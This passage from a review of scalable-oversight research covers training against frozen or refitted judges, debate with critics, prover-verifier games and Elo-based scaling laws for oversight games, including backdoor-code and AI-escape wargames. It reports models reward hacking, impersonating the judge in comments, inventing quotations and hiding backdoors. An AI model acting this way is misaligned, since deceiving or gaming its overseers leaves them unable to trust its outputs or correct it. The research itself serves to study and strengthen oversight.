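A further run by Reddy M and Karmakar shows how far training can go. They trained a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to write Python programs, and rewarded it using a simple judge that scored features of the code. They compared a frozen judge with judges they refitted every 25 steps on a tenth of the recent programs. The table shows the average share of tests passed over the last 25 of 400 steps.

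| Source of the reward | Tests passed at the end |
|---|---|
| Frozen judge | 6.3% |
| Judge refitted on a language model's opinions | 28.8% |
| Judge refitted on real test results | 39.7% |
| Running the tests on every program | 46.0% |

With the frozen judge, the model's programs passed up to 61.7% of the tests partway through training, then shrank to about 17 tokens of useless code while the judge's scores kept rising. Refitting the judge prevented most of the damage, but refitting it to the language model's opinions worked less well because they were off by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each row comes from a single run, and even the run that used every test ended below its peak of 68.7%, so the exact differences could change with a repeat.

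### Training with a critic

In most tasks that need oversight, nobody can run a test to correct the judge. In a training experiment published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues therefore kept the judge frozen throughout and added a critic instead. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge.

In the baseline, the model reasons privately and writes a solution, and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The model's reward, r, is the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic, which reads the solution and writes a critique before the judge votes. The critic's reward is 1 − r. A third version lets the solver reply to the critique. A separate run bases the reward on the answer key instead, to show how much the model could learn from perfect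 feedback.

The solver's highest accuracy on new problems was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with a critic and 77.3% with the answer key. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. There were three runs with the judge alone, four with a critic and one with the answer key. The statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the two-point gain look more certain than it is.

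The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. As in the image games, this stability matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

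To track the judge, the experiment uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the verdicts match the truth. It counts right answers approved (TP), wrong answers rejected (TN), wrong answers approved (FP) and right answers rejected (FN):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The score is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. A hypothetical case with 70 right and 30 wrong answers shows how the score reflects a solver having learned to exploit the judge.

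| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong answers approved | 6 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Share of all answers approved | 69% | 93% |
| Judge accuracy | 87% | 75% |
| MCC | 0.69 | 0.33 |

In the second column, the solver's reward is 24 points higher, but it is no better at mathematics. MCC halves, while plain accuracy falls much less. MCC also shifts slightly as the solver improves, even if the judge's two error rates don't change. For a judge that approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, MCC falls from 0.70 to 0.68 when the share of right answers grows from 65% to 75%. This drop is too small to explain a steady decline like the baseline's.

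Part of debate's stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate to keep the two players stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so after the same number of steps the solver had faced less pressure to exploit the judge. Tests of earlier against later versions of the players suggest that both stopped improving well before training ended, so a delayed collapse is less likely but still possible.

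Debate also needed a length limit to work. In early trials, the critic won almost every time by writing very long critiques, which the judge favoured. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also ruled out longer explanations that the judge might have needed. Kenton and colleagues think that without such measures, training on debate will by default teach the players to exploit the judge. They also discuss a similar experiment on easier mathematics, in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic did learn to win with false objections.

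### A weaker judge and more turns

The team then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. When the judge saw only the solution, the solver quickly learned to exploit the judge. Adding a critique slowed the decline in MCC, and adding a rebuttal after the critique slowed it further. Accuracy was also lowest with the solution alone and highest with both extra turns. With both, the solver came close to the accuracy it reached when trained with the standard judge and a critique. In early trials with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal showed no benefit.

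Under the weakened judge with a rebuttal, MCC started lower than under the standard judge with a critique but declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that the rate of decline may matter more than the level. One possible reason is that a solver can still learn from a weak judge, though slowly. If a judge approves 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a right answer still gets 0.2 more reward on average, and over many problems the solver learns to give more of them. If a judge starts out much better but comes to approve wrong answers as often as right ones, the solver no longer learns mathematics from its approval, and anything it does learn is about the judge. The suggestion is a hypothesis more than a finding, because it rests on a comparison of a few training curves.

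In the debates, the critic invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the solver answered in capital letters. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal. In another run, the experimenters told both players to mislead the weakened judge. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as without it, apparently because solving the problem was the easier way to win.

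The judge can also limit oversight when the critic knows the truth. A separate test with a fixed solver used the answer key to train critics. A critic that only had to say whether a solution was right learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the frozen judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its votes may have been too noisy, for the critic to learn from them.

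### Training the verifier and paying for legibility

Another approach keeps retraining the verifier on solutions that fool it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the toy prover-verifier games of 2021 to language models and school mathematics. One model from the GPT-4 family is rewarded for correct solutions that convince a smaller verifier when it plays the helpful prover, and for wrong solutions that convince the verifier when it plays the sneaky prover. In each round, the experimenters first use the answer key to train a new verifier on solutions from all earlier rounds, then train the prover against it.

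The relative size of the verifier, measured by the computing used to train it, was a setting of the experiment.

| Verifier's computing compared with the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, with weak provers and solutions that are hard to check |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Stable training |
| Equal | Accurate provers, but solutions that are hard to check and a verifier that doesn't become harder to fool |

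Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all, while a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. Poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures. Among the verifier sizes at which training was stable, larger verifiers were more robust. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood three kinds of attack from the second round on, for as long as the experimenters kept trying. One with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of them until the fourth retraining.

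They also asked people to check solutions within 45 seconds. When the prover trained only for correct answers, its solutions became longer and eventually unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds and ended up about as easy as the original model's. However, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved only about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the prover trained only for correct answers.

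Kim and Lee try to avoid this loss, known as the legibility tax, by dividing the work between two models. They train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it. A translator rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it, and loses reward if it changes the solver's answer. A sneaky version of the translator receives the correct answer and writes a solution that supports a different one, which gives the verifier false solutions to learn from.

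Kim and Lee used two older models, Llama-2-7B for the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. On 1,024 new problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9%. A single prover trained in the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. But that prover had to write its checkable solution without working on the problem first, which they acknowledge could also have contributed to its low score.

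The translator matches the solver's accuracy almost entirely because it must keep the solver's answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. A translator that copied the solution word for word would score just as well, so matching accuracy can't show whether the solutions became easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the translations generally became shorter and better structured, but nobody tested whether people could check them more reliably. About 43% of the solver's answers were wrong, and translation preserves those mistakes, so the verifier's ability to reject a well-written argument for a wrong answer matters as much as it did before.

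## How oversight success falls as the capability gap grows

Most oversight experiments compare a few pairs of models. A developer who plans to rely on a protocol also needs to know how quickly its performance falls as the prover improves, ideally before the stronger prover exists. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) estimates this by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and an adversary and giving each an Elo rating, as in chess.

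### Two ratings for every model

If the overseer has rating O and the adversary has rating A, the Elo formula gives

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins with probability 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues had many pairs of language models play each game, and fitted two ratings to each model's results, one as overseer and one as adversary. These ratings apply only to that game. They took the models' general ratings from a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. A model 400 points behind another on the leaderboard may be much closer to it in a particular game, or further behind.

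They expect the curve that links the two kinds of rating to be flat at each end and rise in a straight line between them. A simple counting game showed all three parts. Players take turns counting up from 1, each saying the next one to four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. The weakest models can't play sensibly, so slightly higher general ratings don't improve their play. Among stronger models, game ratings rise with general ratings. The player who starts can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21, so a model that has learned this strategy can't improve any further.

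The slope of the rising part is the number of game points a model gains for each general point. Suppose an overseer and an adversary with the same general rating are evenly matched, and the adversary then improves by 400 general points. If the adversaries' slope is 1, the overseer's chance of winning drops from 50% to 9%. If the slope is 0.5, the adversary gains only 200 game points and the overseer still wins 24% of the time. If the slope is zero, the overseer's chance stays at 50%. A task therefore suits oversight when the adversaries' slope is shallow and the overseers' slope is steep. It also helps if the overseer has a higher game rating than an adversary of the same general capability.

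### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues fitted these curves for four games.

- Mafia: one player secretly belongs to the mafia and eliminates a villager each night. By day, the survivors discuss whom to suspect and vote somebody out. The adversary plays the mafia member and the overseer plays the villagers. Both sides' ratings rose with general capability, the overseers' faster.
- Debate: the adversaries are the debaters, and the overseer is a judge that can't see the source text. More capable models were better judges but not better debaters.
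- Backdoor code: the adversary alters a working program so that it still passes a set of hidden tests but fails on one input that the adversary names. The overseer has to recognise that the program contains a backdoor. Overseers had higher ratings than adversaries, but the adversaries' ratings rose faster.
- Wargames: an AI system at a fictional company tries to gain trust and escape, while a monitor tries to stop it. Overseers' ratings rose faster here too. Gemini 2.0 Flash narrates the events and decides who wins, so the ratings partly measure whose plans Gemini finds convincing.

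In the backdoor game, stronger adversaries wrote more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than weaker models' working backdoors. The game's slope therefore reflects programming skill more than skill at hiding backdoors, and it may flatten once nearly every model can write a working backdoor.

The flat slope for debaters may be an effect of the set-up, because Engels and colleagues instructed models to argue for an answer but did not train them to win. In Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, a solver rewarded for a judge's approval learned to impersonate the judge. Without such training, Engels and colleagues' debaters had no opportunity to learn this kind of tactic.

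### Passing trust up a chain

Nested oversight divides a large capability gap into small steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one and, if this succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. The chain fails if any step fails, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each step.

Suppose a weak overseer would succeed against a strong system 60% of the time. Adding a model of intermediate strength between them creates two steps, each with a smaller capability gap. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the chain succeeds 64% of the time, which is better than direct oversight. At 75% per step, the chain's success rate falls to 56%, which is worse. Each step needs a success rate of √0.6, or about 77.5%, to break even. Errors compound across the steps, as they do when a model splits a problem into parts.

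The head start decides which of these cases applies. If both slopes are 1, the general gap is g, the overseer's head start is h, and the chain has n equal steps, then

P(chain succeeds) = (1 + 10^((g/n − h)/400))^(−n).

The table gives the results for a general gap of 800 points.

| Overseer's head start | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | below 0.01% |
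| 400 points | 9.1% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 23.0% |
| 800 points | 50.0% | 82.6% | 88.3% | 85.4% |

Without a head start, even an overseer almost as capable as the adversary loses about half the time, so every extra step makes the whole chain less likely to succeed. With a large head start, an overseer nearly always wins against a slightly stronger model, and a few small steps are much safer than one big one. But each step carries a small risk however close the two models are in capability, so adding more steps eventually makes the chain more likely to fail. In the bottom row, each of the ten steps fails about 1.6% of the time.

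Engels and colleagues applied the same reasoning to their fitted curves. With the best number of steps for each game, the success rates at a general gap of 400 points are 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoor code and 9.4% for wargames. The wargames figure depends on the fitted slopes, the head start and the number of steps, so its closeness to the 9% from the plain Elo formula is a coincidence.

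Debate's 51.7% success rate is hardly better than guessing, since a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time. The rates in the other three games are far lower, but an overseer that plays those games at random almost never wins. Success in those three games falls close to zero at a gap of about 1,000 points, while success in debate levels off near 50%.

The experiments did not include a chain of steps, so the calculation multiplies results from single steps and assumes that they are independent. It also assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once an overseer has beaten it in a game. But a mafia member that the villagers vote out has only failed to deceive them in that game, and it might still deceive as an overseer.

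Experiments that train models through a chain of progressively larger teachers have given conflicting results. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned a task and then taught larger models. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 77.7% when taught directly, and at most 76.8% when the skill passed through models of intermediate size. *Trust Functions* (2026) found the opposite on strategy games. With a filter that estimates when to trust the weaker teacher's labels, a chain ending at 14 billion parameters scored 48.2, compared with 44.1 for direct teaching by the smallest model. Without the filter, the chain led by only one point, 39.1 to 38.1. This suggests that the quality of each step matters more than the number of steps. The results concern skill rather than trust, because no model in either experiment was trying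 to deceive its teacher or its student.

### Extending the curves beyond the data

The models that Engels and colleagues list have general ratings from 1,103 (Llama 3.2 3B) to 1,377 (a version of ChatGPT-4o), a range of 274 points. No two were 400 points apart, so all four success rates depend on extending the fitted lines by at least 126 points.

The calculation also assumes that the lines stay straight, though the counting game showed that they can flatten. Success will fall faster than predicted if overseers reach their limit before adversaries do, and more slowly if adversaries reach theirs first. Results from weaker models can't show which will happen.

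The study's models are old. In late November 2026, the closest entry to its strongest model ranked 101st of 427 on Arena (2026), the leaderboard that supplied the general ratings. Nobody appears to have repeated the four games with newer models, although *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites the decline in oversight success as an existing result.

A related experiment suggests that skill at oversight may not closely follow general capability. In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) had ten models play 14,000 games of a smaller version of Mafia. A detective who knows the mafia member's identity can tell a villager, the mafia member denies it, and the villager's vote usually decides the game. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was correct 50.6% of the time, about the same as guessing, and ranked below Llama 3.1 8B as a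 detector. Yet Arena ranks Claude Sonnet 4 186th, Grok 3 Mini no higher than 213th and Llama 3.1 8B 354th. A trend across many models can still hold despite such exceptions, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular model will oversee well.

Costa and Vicente also use a different formula for the probability p that the mafia wins:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d).

Here m measures how well the mafia member deceives, d how well the detective gets the truth across, and v how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. A higher-rated overseer always does better in the Elo formula, but here a more responsive villager does better only if the detective is more convincing than the mafia member. Raising v from 0.5 to 2 cuts the mafia's chance of winning from 38% to 12% if m − d is −1, but raises it from 62% to 88% if m − d is 1.

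This matches the gullible judge, who does better with a good critic and worse with a bad one. A single rating for a debate judge can hide this, because it averages over the opponents the judge faced. On combinations of models left out of the fit, the formula's squared error was 76.6% lower than that of always predicting 50%. That is an easy baseline to beat, and the games covered only 140 of the 1,000 possible combinations.

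Elasky and colleagues provide some evidence from 2026 models on how the gap affects debate. They replaced the smaller Qwen judge in the code debates with the larger Qwen model, which had also been the debater. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points of macro-F1 to 3.3, mainly because the stronger judge did much better under consultancy. Oversight can therefore become less reliable as the gap grows while debate's advantage over consultancy increases, and a curve for one doesn't predict the other.

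### Measuring whether lying pays

Elo ratings measure how often an overseer beats a system told to deceive it, but not whether a system free to choose would gain by deceiving. The agent score difference (ASD), from Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, is meant to measure the advantage of honesty over deception. It is log p(true) − log p(false), where each p is the probability the judge assigns to an answer after the system has argued for it. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1.

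The score doesn't depend on how often current models choose the truth on their own, so researchers can compare debate and consultancy without deciding how often the consultant should lie. The measure even works for a judge that receives no help, since a system seeking agreement would then give the answer the judge already believes.

The first test used 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models arguing. The researchers used squared errors instead of logarithms because the logarithm of zero is infinite. By their formula, the score is twice the difference between the two beliefs and can be at most 2.

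| Protocol | ASD |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, with no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate scored highest, but only modestly above the judge alone. The unaided judge's ASD of 1.24 means that it gave the true answer a probability of about 81% on average. This rose to about 85% when the debaters argued at the same time. Consultancy did much worse than no help. The judge believed the consultant almost as readily when it argued for the false answer as when it argued for the true one, with a difference in belief of only 0.14 to 0.18. A single argument without questions did not have this effect, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation gave the consultant a chance to mislead the judge.

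They also tried to predict what happens as provers get stronger. They measured each model's persuasiveness by its expected score, weighting each answer by how often the model would argue for it if it favoured the more rewarding one. More persuasive models had a higher ASD in debate, while consultancy showed no clear trend. The debate result is weaker than it looks because persuasiveness and ASD are not independent. When a model debates a copy of itself and both speak at once, the judge reads the same exchange whichever copy is honest, so both measures are determined by the probability the judge gives the correct answer. As long as the judge leans towards that answer, raising the probability raises both measures. The trend also rests on five provers, two of which were the same models as two others with a calculator added.

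An average can hide the cases that matter most. For example, a system may tell the truth on 99 questions but lie on one about whether code has a security hole, because that lie gets more agreement. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest examining a protocol's lowest scores as well as its average in future tests.
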